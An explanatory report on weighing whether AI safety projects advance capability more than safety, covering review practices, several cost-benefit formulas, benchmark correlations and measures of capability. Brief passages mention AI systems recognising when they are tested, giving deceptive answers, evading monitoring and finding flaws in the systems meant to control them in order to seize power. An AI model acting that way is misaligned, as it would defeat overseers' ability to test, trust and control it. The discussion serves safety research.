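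Publishing the details of reviews makes relabelling easier to detect. Since June 2025, NIH has required biosafety committees to post their minutes online if it funds their institutions for certain genetic research. GAO has recommended that the health department also publish the results of its risk reviews and the steps researchers took to reduce risk. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. An outside specialist could use minutes to compare what a board approved with what the team later published, though this would not reveal every change of wording.

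Researchers may fill in a form without much thought when it is long, most projects are harmless and nobody reads the answers closely. NeurIPS's checklist takes authors and reviewers less effort than a written statement, but a ticked box shows only that the paper mentions a harm. Stanford's panel replies to researchers with questions, which makes it harder for them to rely on stock phrases. This takes faculty time, which would be scarce if every AI project needed it.

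Sorting projects by risk can save that time. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* argues that quick reviews for low-risk projects would reduce fatigue and leave committees more attention for the dangerous ones. NIH proposed something similar in its draft biosafety policy of August 2026, which would cover all biohazards in the research it funds but reduce paperwork for low-risk work. However, a dangerous project mistakenly sorted into the lowest tier gets even less scrutiny than before.

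Reviewers also have more to fear from wrongly approving a study than from wrongly blocking one, even when blocking it would do more harm. If a pathogen escapes from an approved experiment, investigators can find the form and the people who signed it. But patients who might have benefited from a better tuberculosis drug will never know that a board blocked the study that would have led to it. The 2026 policy adds to the pressure on reviewers to be cautious by punishing institutions that miss dangerous research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology worries that researchers will come to see the possible penalties as more important than the public health benefits of their work.

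The remedies for delayed or blocked research are the weakest. Deadlines for decisions limit delays, but only if a board exists to meet them. Publicity helps when someone organises it. Treatment Action Group's count made the loss from the tuberculosis suspensions visible by giving a number and listing the affected states, and the ASM wrote to object that the research was already under close review. Both groups could respond because the projects were already running. A study that a board rejects at the proposal stage, or that a researcher never proposes, usually has no such defenders. A board could learn something about these losses by recording what it blocked and checking a few years later whether other groups had done the same work, and whether it helped or harmed anyone.

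## Calculating whether a project helps safety more than it speeds up danger

Funders have to judge a project before its effects are known, which may take years. AI safety researchers have proposed several short formulas for making this judgment. Each compares how much a project advances safety with how much it advances capability. The formulas differ mainly in how much weight they give to lost time, and this difference is large enough to reverse the result for an ordinary project.

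Below, *s* is the counterfactual amount of safety research a project adds, and *c* is the counterfactual amount of capability research it adds, intentionally or not.

### Shares of the remaining work

Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, start from two amounts of unfinished research. Researchers must complete *G* more units of work before anyone can build AGI, and *F* more units before anyone can make it "friendly", meaning that it has values people would favour. If they finish the work on building AGI first, the result is an unfriendly AGI. If they finish the safety work first, it is a friendly one. The friendliness ratio is *F* / *G*, and a project does net good only if

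*s* / *c* > *F* / *G*

The inverse, *c* / *s*, is the project's leakage ratio, the amount of capability research it releases per unit of safety research. To help safety more than it speeds up danger, a project has to complete a larger share of the remaining safety work than of the remaining capability work.

Suppose 2,000 units of safety work and 20 units of capability work remain, so the friendliness ratio is 100. A paper that adds 20 units of safety research and 1 unit of capability research completes 1 percent of the remaining safety work but 5 percent of the remaining capability work. That leaves 1,980 and 19 units, which raises the ratio to about 104, so later research needs an even higher ratio of safety to capability work to compensate.

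In a milder example, 2,000 and 200 units remain, so a project needs a ratio of at least 10. Gooen and Shovelain apply this threshold to three imaginary projects. A mathematics paper with a ratio of 11 and a piece of technical advocacy with a ratio of 14 pass. A simulation of a rat, with a ratio of 6, fails even though most of what it produces is safety research.

These verdicts depend on the belief that making AGI safe takes far more work than building it. One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that safety research mostly has to turn the problem of friendly AI into one that capable AI could solve, which may take less work than building AGI. If *F* is half of *G*, the required ratio is 0.5 and the rat simulation passes easily. The model also assumes that nothing people do after AGI arrives can change the outcome. If they have years to correct an early AGI, the condition matters much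 less.

A second model adds the speed at which everyone else is working. Let *S* be the safety research that the rest of the world produces in a year and *K* the capability research it produces. A research group that wants the safety work to finish first, and that adds *s* and *c* every year, needs

*s* > (*F* / *G*) × (*c* + *K*) − *S*

Suppose 2,000 units of safety research and 200 of capability research remain, and the rest of the world produces 2 and 20 units a year, respectively. To complete the safety research in time, the group must produce 198 units of it a year, even if it leaks no capability research. Each unit it leaks per year raises that requirement by 10 units a year. Gooen and Shovelain called their figures "a bit depressing". They also noted that a leak matters only if it reaches whoever eventually builds AGI, so safety groups could share risky results among themselves, as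 Conjecture's private tier allows.

By the same numbers, *F* / *G* is too strict a test for a single project. Without the rat simulation, the world finishes its 200 units of capability work in ten years and completes 20 units of safety research in that time. Suppose the simulation adds 6 units of safety research and 1 of capability research. AGI then arrives about 18 days earlier, so the world loses a tenth of a unit of safety research and ends up with 25.9 units instead of 20. The remaining work is slightly more lopsided, but people are better prepared when AGI arrives. The friendliness ratio is a target for the whole field, while a single project only has to produce more safety research than is lost when AGI arrives earlier.

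### Beating the world's ratio

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey proposed a test with a much lower bar. A project helps if

*s* / *c* > *S* / *K*

Carey assumes that AI turns out well if the ratio of all safety research to all capability research exceeds some required level, which nobody knows. Anything that raises the ratio therefore raises the chance of a good outcome. If the world has put 3 units of work into safety and 97 into capability, the ratio is 0.031. A project that adds one unit of each raises it to 4/98, or 0.041. For a reader who thinks the required level is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.01 to 1 on a logarithmic scale, that project raises the chance of success from about 25 to 31 percent. A project that adds 20 units of capability for every unit of safety also raises the ratio, because 1/20, or 0.05, is more than 0.031.

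Carey concluded that a typical safety researcher should worry a little less about leaking capability and a little more about contributing enough to safety. He made exceptions for research on dangerous designs outside current methods, such as self-improving systems, and for research on AI timelines that uncovers what drives progress.

Gooen objected that if the average project does a lot of harm, one that does slightly less is still harmful. Carey's assumptions rule this out, because in his model an average project brings the same outcome forward without changing it, and so does no harm. The objection succeeds if the lost time had other uses that the ratio of safety to capability research does not include, such as letting governments write laws.

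Commenters on a post by Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, about secrecy in AI research worked through a version of the test that uses the ratio of safety to capability research over all future work. This is a better comparison than today's ratio because a project that brings AGI forward removes time from the end of the period before AGI, not from the present. If the world will devote 20 percent of its AI research to safety in the last years before AGI, the required ratio is 20/80, or 0.25. A project with one unit of safety for every ten of capability passes against today's ratio of 0.031 but fails against 0.25. A reply to Carey added that forecasters should give extra weight to futures in which the outcome is close, because a single project can change the outcome there. The world has probably become more careful in those futures, which raises the required ratio further.

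The comparison should also include a research group's own later work. Suppose the rest of the world produces 3 units of safety and 97 of capability every year, and one unusually careful group adds 3 and 1. Together they produce 6 and 98, a safety-to-capability ratio of 0.061. If the group then gets a result with a ratio of 0.05, it should keep the result private. That ratio is higher than the rest of the world's 0.031, but publishing the result would use up time in which the group would have done better.

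The discussion also produced a partial defence of Gooen's objection. Future research is uncertain, so if the average outcome is failure, success depends on luck. An average result then does harm because it leaves fewer chances for luck. Suppose 100 more research results will appear before AGI, safety is on course to fall 10 units short, and chance adds or subtracts about 1 unit per result. Luck makes up the shortfall about 16 percent of the time. If the first 19 results are exactly average, the expected shortfall is still 10 units, but only 81 results remain that could turn out better than expected, and the chance of success drops to about 13 percent.

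### Work that more people cannot speed up

All of these tests assume that a larger workforce can produce safety research faster. Nate Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some safety research can't be sped up this way. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, kept hearing researchers defend projects by saying the work advanced alignment more than capability. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good.

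In Soares's toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are made up of five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are made up of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step depends on the one before. Four researchers can work on these pieces at once, but a thousand more would not get them done any sooner.

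If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work. Counting total output, as Carey does, would make that project look very good.

The example depends on AGI arriving just after the serial work finishes. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 50 years, the 25-year pieces have a 50 percent chance of being finished in time, and losing two years lowers that to 46 percent. The loss is still serious, but a funder could weigh it against other gains. If AGI is only five years away, people won't finish the 25-year pieces anyway, so losing two years doesn't change their chance of being finished in time.

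Soares supports the premise with cases from the history of science. Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry both required someone to spend years rethinking basic concepts, and Soares suspects that fields often need a new generation of researchers before they can find a better framework. Christiano disagrees that alignment work is serial while capability work is parallel, and says Soares offers no real evidence for this claim. That is a little harsh, since the historical cases show that some research has progressed serially. But they don't show how much of alignment research will progress that way, or how long its longest sequence is, and the result of the calculation depends on both.

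Commenters on the post pointed out that building AGI may also involve steps that people have to take one after another. If so, only work on those steps brings AGI closer, and a safety project may not speed it up if its leaked results only help with work that can be done in parallel. Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster when many people join in, as it does in wartime. Someone replied that nobody yet understands alignment well enough to treat it as engineering. AI systems may also shorten the sequence, if they can do the research themselves and think faster than people.

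Soares favours some research that could advance AI capabilities. He is more positive about theoretical work on the nature of goals and optimization, because it is serial and mainstream AI researchers are less likely to use it. He concedes that unusual research is likely to shorten the time to AGI by more if it shortens it at all. A 1 percent chance of bringing AGI forward by two years has about the same expected effect on timing as bringing it forward by a week for certain, so a funder should not dismiss a project's effect on capabilities only because it is unlikely.

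### Christiano's three numbers

Christiano made his own calculation in 2023, in reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the post that asked for overwhelming arguments. He thought the debate needed numbers and supplied three:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. He put it at 1 to 10 percent.
- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capability if they ignore the problem, relative to how much they would speed it up by working on capability directly. He guessed 10 percent.
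- *C* is the harm of bringing capability forward by a month divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. He guessed 10.

In a month, safety researchers produce one month of safety progress. They also bring capability forward by *A* × *B* months, and each of those months does *C* times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. So

harm / benefit = *A* × *B* × *C*

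With Christiano's guesses, the harm is 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. The value of 10 for *C* comes from supposing that safety research is about a tenth of all useful preparation. Speeding up safety research by a month advances only that tenth, while bringing AI forward by a month takes a month away from all of that preparation.

Harm equals benefit when *B* = 1 / (*A* × *C*), which gives the break-even values in the last column.

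| *A* | *C* | Harm / benefit if *B* = 0.1 | If *B* = 1 | If *B* = 10 | Break-even *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 100% | 1,000% | 1 |

Christiano's impression was that many people in AI safety put *B* at about 1, and at about 10 for the alignment work they consider good. A value above 1 sounds absurd, because it would mean that safety researchers advance capability more by accident than they would by trying, but these people may believe that safety researchers have unusually original ideas. Christiano regarded the value of *B* as the most important disagreement, and there are few measurements that could settle it.

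A single best guess for *B* can also mislead. If someone thinks *B* is probably 0.1 but sees a 10 percent chance that it is 10, their expected value for *B* is about 1.1. With *A* at 10 percent and *C* at 10, the expected harm is then slightly larger than the benefit, even though this person thinks the harm is most likely to be small.

Christiano's value for *C* may also become outdated, because he expected *C* to rise as the rest of society began to prepare for AI. He mentioned 2, 10 and 100 as possible numbers of activities comparable in importance to safety research. If *A* and *B* are both 10 percent, the break-even value of *C* is 100, the highest of those numbers.

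He also thought the formula overstated the harm. It treats capability research as the only thing that brings AI closer, but faster chips, experience with products and a growing workforce also do. Christiano attributed less than 30 percent of the total to capability research, so his personal estimate of the harm was nearer 1 percent of the benefit. Another comment in the debate gave a reason to think the harm is larger. If helping to found AI companies counts as capability work, the safety community did a large part of the past decade's capability work. Christiano's *B* covers only the side effects of safety research, so it excludes that contribution.

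### Why an average can mislead about one project

The formula describes a whole field, but a funder has to decide about one project at a time. Suppose a field consists of 100 projects of equal benefit, with *A* at 10 percent and *C* at 10. Ninety-nine do nothing for capability, and one has a *B* of 10. The average *B* is 0.1, so the field does 100 units of good and 10 units of harm, as Christiano's upper estimate implies. But one project does all the harm and only 1 unit of the good, so blocking it would remove all the harm and 1 percent of the benefit.

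For a single project, a funder can use a version of the formula that drops the averages. Adding *s* units of safety research saves *s* / *S* years of safety progress, and adding *c* units of capability research brings capability forward by *c* / *K* years. The benefit exceeds the harm if

*s* / *c* > *C* × *S* / *K*

Carey's test is the special case in which *C* is 1. Christiano's higher value makes the threshold ten times as high, but the world's ratio is so low that most safety projects can still meet it. Unlike Gooen and Shovelain's first model, this form also doesn't require figures for how much work remains. A funder needs to know only how the project compares with a year of each kind of research.

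The benefit varies between projects as much as the harm does. If a project delivers only a twentieth of the safety progress its authors expect, Christiano's upper estimate of 10 percent becomes 200 percent. He suspects that many arguments about net harm arise because the critic thinks the work does nothing for safety. In that case, the funder already has a good reason to refuse, and arguing over capability distracts from it.

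### What else the researcher could do

Avoiding capabilities externalities also sets back safety research. Christiano guessed that if the safety field gave up 30 percent of its possible topics, the loss would be at least two to four times worse than cutting all safety work by 30 percent, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics. Four times can't be literally right, since that would be 120 percent of the field's output. But even twice would be a 60 percent loss, to avoid a harm that he put at 1 to 10 percent.

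This argument is based on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative. If a project's harm is 10 percent of its benefit, a researcher should switch to a harmless alternative only if the alternative is more than 90 percent as useful. By this test, researchers should drop many projects that do net good, because something better is available, and keep many that have an obvious externality.

People are now having this argument about training AI systems to help with safety research. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes efforts to make models better at skills such as philosophical reasoning. Its author fears that these skills would also speed up AI development, and that shorter timelines would take effort away from every other safety project. Campaigning for a pause and developing ways to verify computer use both take calendar time, which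 better AI might not replace. The author prefers work such as stopping models from recognising when they are being tested, which seems less risky and about as productive.

In a long reply, the author, apparently the decision theory and AI researcher Caspar Oesterheld, accepts that such effects exist but thinks they are small. AI companies already spend enormous effort on general abilities such as coding and AI research, so an outside group can hardly add to them. According to the reply, the main reason to avoid working on those abilities is that the effort would be redundant. This replaceability shrinks a project's benefits as well as its harms. Suppose a project would do 10 units of good and 4 of harm if nobody else were working on it, but companies would soon have produced 90 percent of both. The project then adds only 1 unit of good and 0.4 of harm. Its net value is still positive, at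 0.6 units, but a harmless project that does 2 units of good is more than three times as valuable.

The post's author finds it hard to believe three claims together: that outsiders can easily improve models' philosophical reasoning, that this reasoning overlaps with general ability, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements in general ability. The reply draws an analogy to Ainu, a language of northern Japan with few remaining speakers. One of those speakers could make models much better at debating in Ainu but could do little to improve their debating in English, even though both draw on the same skills. A neglected skill can therefore be easy to improve even if it overlaps with one that companies have worked on for years.

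The analogy shows that the position is consistent, but not that philosophy resembles Ainu. The post gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, a seemingly narrow trick with very broad effects. According to the reply, such cases are exceptions, and the greater concern is abilities that would help an AI seize power but that no company is trying to build, such as finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Outsiders could have a large effect on these abilities because nobody else is working on them.

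Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, gives another reason to question the assumption of redundancy. Safety researchers often assume that AI companies have already thought of any capability idea a safety researcher might raise, but some problems are so complicated, and have so many plausible approaches, that specialists will not have explored them all. An outsider may suggest one they missed. Understanding intelligence is probably one of these problems. A funder could therefore assume redundancy for improvements to standard methods and ask for a separate argument when a project's ideas are new.

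A safety researcher's net effect on capability, like a project's, depends on what would have happened otherwise. With Christiano's *B* of 10 percent, someone who chooses safety research over a job in capability research reduces their effect on capability by 90 percent, at least if nobody else fills that job. Someone who would otherwise have become a doctor adds slightly to capability.

### What a month of delay buys

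In Christiano's formula, *C* is a fixed number, but the value of a month depends on what people do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models two sources of danger separately. State hazard comes from having an AI model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates every month the model is there. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on the size of the advance, regardless of how long that takes. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so it reduces total risk only if safety research makes good use of the extra time.

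The paper uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, of about 1.39. Suppose an extra month at the start adds 0.02 of state hazard. The month reduces total risk if the research done in it lowers all later hazard by more than 0.02 / 1.39, or about 1.4 percent. If the research lowers later hazard by less than that, bringing capability forward reduces risk and *C* is negative.

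Safety research is far more productive than that in Gan's scenario. When it receives all of a company's computing power, it halves the hazard in about three months, a reduction of roughly 21 percent a month. But safety research receives only 5 percent of the computing power in an ordinary month, so a month lost to a capabilities externality would have reduced the hazard by less. Gan fitted the productivity figure to the forecasters' judgements, not to measurements.

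The figure also determines whether delay can work. In the scenario, the final model is 57 times as hazardous as the proposed monthly limit allows, so researchers have to halve the hazard nearly six times. That takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months, including a permitted 12-month delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and the schedule.

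*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a second model, which compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the latter delays new capabilities. With the baseline budget, doing more safety research early with computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule tested that also slows capability research lowers that chance by no more than one further percentage point. In this scenario, the amount of safety research matters much more than a modest change in the pace of capability progress, which favours Christiano's side of the argument.

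The same paper finds an exception. Committing computing power to safety before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. A funder who wants to start early therefore has more reason to choose projects that advance capability only slightly than one who can wait to see which methods work. Both papers simulate one invented company, so their percentages illustrate how the model behaves and do not forecast actual risks.

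### One project under each test

Suppose a team builds a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning. People can use it to catch deceptive answers, and companies can use it to train models that reason better. Suppose also that the world produces 3 units of safety research and 97 units of capability research a year, and the tool adds one unit of each. It therefore brings safety forward by four months and capability by about four days. A real project would be far smaller, but shrinking both effects equally would not change the verdicts.

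| Test | Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gooen and Shovelain | Ten times as much safety work remains as capability work | Net harmful: the project's ratio is 1 and it needs 10 |
| Carey | The world's ratio stays at 0.031 | Net good |
| Carey, using the future ratio | Safety rises to 20 percent of research before AGI | Net good: the bar is 0.25 |
| Soares, parallel project | A long sequence of other research determines when alignment is finished | Net harmful: four days lost, nothing gained |
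| Soares, serial project | The tool shortens that sequence by four months | Net good |
| Christiano | *C* is 10 | Net good: harm is 31 percent of benefit |
| Christiano | *C* is 100 | Net harmful: harm is about three times the benefit |

Christiano's break-even value of *C* for this project is about 32. His formula would match Gooen and Shovelain's requirement of 10 to 1 if *C* were about 323. That value is hard to justify for a project whose only downside is four days, so their verdict is the easiest to set aside. Soares's verdict is harder to dismiss because it depends on whether later research has to wait for the tool, and two experts might disagree about that.

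Even if the project does net good, the team may have a better option. With *C* at 10, the harm cancels about 1.2 of the four months gained, leaving 2.8. A harmless project would be better if it brought safety forward by more than 2.8 months, about 70 percent of the four months gained by the original project.

If *C* is 10, doubling the estimate of the tool's effect on capability would not change Christiano's conclusion, but raising *C* to 100 would. Estimates of *C* vary at least tenfold. Unlike the other inputs, *C* is roughly the same for every project that speeds up general capability, so a funder could estimate it once and publish the reasoning. Applicants would then only have to argue for what their own projects would add.

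## Measuring how much safety work raises AI capability

Most figures for how much safety research speeds up capability are guesses, including the 10 percent in Christiano's formula. Test scores could replace some of the guesswork, but some safety scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such scores are. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

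### Correlating safety tests with capability

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns on which the rows differ most. A model's capability score is its total on that combination:

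capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. This single score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next they gave the models each safety test, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They compared the models' rankings on the two scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100 percent when the rankings match and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank the same on both scores except that the top two swap places, the correlation is 90 percent. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40 percent as low.

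| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33% |
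| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

By the researchers' count, around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to general capability. The results were similar when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing power used to train each model.

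A test's topic was a poor predictor of its result. The two ethics tests in the table had correlations of 82 and −50 percent, perhaps because one measures a model's knowledge of morality and the other its behavior. Robustness tests for image classifiers differed even more. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find confusing, had a 98 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered images had a −42 percent correlation. Ren and colleagues gave plausible arguments for and against most of the research areas and concluded that such arguments predict the measurements badly. A screening rule that cleared all "robustness research" would be similarly unreliable.

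The choice of formula matters too. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 96 percent, while a direct measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy correlated at only 20 percent. For a model that always states the same confidence, the Brier score is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

In the earlier example of a model that is overconfident by 20 points, only 0.04 of the Brier score of 0.25 comes from overconfidence. The rest comes from the second term, which shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

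A strongly negative correlation between a safety benchmark and capability protects against safetywashing, but a company could still improve its score by releasing a less capable model. For example, stronger models know more that could help someone build a weapon, so a company can't improve its score on a weapons safety benchmark by training a better model in the ordinary way.

These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they could change. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests measured something separate from capability in earlier models but not in later ones. They also left out work on transparency, anomaly detection and hidden backdoors because those areas lacked well-established tests. This is a serious gap for a funder because interpretability is one of the areas where people now worry about spillover.

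### What one project causes

The correlations show whether more capable models get higher safety scores, but a funder wants to know whether a safety project raises capability. They also don't fully establish whether capability itself raises safety scores, because a rich company can afford both better models and more safety work.

Suppose five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on capability and get the same scores on safety, so the correlation is 100 percent. If a new method adds 5 points of safety to every model without changing capability, it has no capabilities externality, but the correlation is still 100 percent. The same is true if the method adds 5 points of capability and no safety. A project can therefore do well or badly on differential progress without affecting the correlation.

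The correlations are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 70 percent. Models from the same company share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

One result in *Safetywashing* is closer to what a funder needs. On average, the chat models' calibration error was 11.5 percent larger than that of the base models, which are text predictors that have not yet been trained to be assistants. This suggests that the training made models worse at judging their own confidence. The correlation between calibration and accuracy was low in both groups, so it did not reveal this change. But developers do many things at once when they make a chat model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one method.

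A controlled experiment could measure how much a safety method raises capability. Researchers would train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, apply the safety method to only one, and compare them on general tests that the method's inventors had not seen. They would need to repeat the training several times to learn how much two copies differ by chance. This is a stricter version of the before-and-after measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

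The result would be in test points, which a funder needs converted to time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. It estimated that the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year on its scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A method that added 0.01 units would equal about six days of progress, and a funder could use that figure for *c* / *K* in the single-project formula. This figure would be an upper limit if companies were about to find the method themselves, and it would leave out any effect on investment.

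### Citations and transfer between skills

Citations are easier to study than models. If capabilities papers often cite a safety paper, the researchers who wrote them at least know about it. But a simple count doesn't distinguish papers that adopt the method from those that mention it in passing, and it misses everything that companies don't publish. It also can't show whether the citing researchers would soon have had the idea anyway. A more useful study would identify the papers that adopted the method and look for independent discoveries from around the same time.

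Ren and colleagues describe a likely case of such borrowing. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. They report that people increasingly use the term for giving a model feedback on each step of its reasoning and for improving its mathematics. Both tests of scalable oversight that they examined correlated with capability at more than 75 percent. This suggests the field has partly merged with ordinary capabilities research, though a shared label doesn't prove that one group built on the other's results.

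Companies could directly observe how their researchers use safety work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that they track whether AI tools speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Its simplest proposals are to evaluate AI on research tasks and survey staff. Randomised comparisons of people and AI systems would take much more effort. A company could adapt these comparisons to measure spillover by giving a new safety tool to a random half of its capabilities researchers and comparing how quickly the two halves finish their work.

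Another kind of evidence is transfer, where training a model on one kind of task improves it on another. Training on logic problems has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests, and teaching a model to follow instructions helps with almost everything. But Oesterheld reports that the capabilities researchers he has talked to usually see little transfer from training on one narrow domain, at least at smaller scales. When he proposes a dataset for improving philosophical reasoning, they often tell him it is too far from the tasks customers care about. Training on huge amounts of varied text transfers very well, but few outside safety projects could pay for it.

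### Which measure of capability to use

The experiments and correlations above all depend on how researchers measure capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes, he argues that the measure could inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *n* words or word fragments, and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

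log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss". They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the proposal but objects to relying on loss alone. He points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure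 of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

This objection is even stronger when the aim is to judge safety research, because much of that research changes how companies train a model after pretraining, as RLHF does. The pretraining loss is already fixed by then, so such a method would appear to have no capabilities externality even if it made the model more capable. Loss is better suited to projects that change pretraining itself, such as those that remove dangerous material from the training text.

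Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid a limit by making its loss look worse without weakening its model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct words a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, and they still support a limit, though they think other ways of slowing AI would work better. A safety researcher who wants to report a small externality has a similar incentive to choose tests that will show one, so someone else should choose the tests.

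Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Funders could cause a similar shift if they penalised only projects that lowered loss, because researchers would have a reason to move to methods that can raise capability without lowering loss.

Training compute is an even cruder measure, because better methods can raise capability without more computing power, and a safety project might leak such methods. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

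Converting test points to time also requires the current rate of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the log-perplexity that OpenAI measured for 13 models on text from its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A method that lowered it by 0.001 would have been worth about 17 days of progress at the earlier rate, but only a little over 2 days at the later one. Epoch AI's older figure of 0.6 units a year may need a similar correction.

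A single overall score can also hide large differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. A project that improved only programming might barely change the general score but speed up AI research considerably. Kaplan suggests also tracking capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is probably the most informative for safety projects, because a modest gain in skill could bring dangerous systems closer by speeding up research.

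### Training models to reason about alignment

A dispute in 2026 shows how much depends on measurements that nobody has made. Oesterheld and others want to improve models' conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that people have to argue about because no experiment or proof can settle them in practice. Much of the work of reducing AI risk requires this kind of reasoning, and models are worse at it because current training depends on answers that someone can check. If AI systems became good at it before they became dangerous, they could help people prepare.

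Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, set out to measure the skill. Their index, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed with Anthropic, combines three tests:

- **LMCA (60 percent of the score):** models rate arguments against short position texts, and the researchers compare these ratings with human ones. The test has 1,461 arguments on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk.
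- **ACCoRD (20 percent):** models state probabilities and preferences, and the researchers check them for consistency. For example, a model should never consider "A and B" more likely than A. The index uses 567 such checks.
- **DTBench (20 percent):** models answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has predicted their behaviour or they are dealing with copies of themselves.

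Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal model to score only about 85 on LMCA, which would limit the whole index to about 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the LMCA arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with her judgement. As a check, several people independently rated about 50 of the arguments. Human raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them.

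Oesterheld accepts that outsiders can easily improve a model's skill at philosophy, that this skill overlaps with general capability, and that companies have already made the easy general improvements. Critics doubt that the first claim can be true if the other two are, but all three can be true if the overlap is only partial. Suppose nine tenths of the skill is general and has already been worked on heavily by companies, while one tenth is specific to philosophy and neglected. Outsiders could easily improve the neglected tenth and add almost nothing to general capability. His example of the Ainu language fits this pattern. The disagreement is therefore about which part of the skill outsiders would improve.

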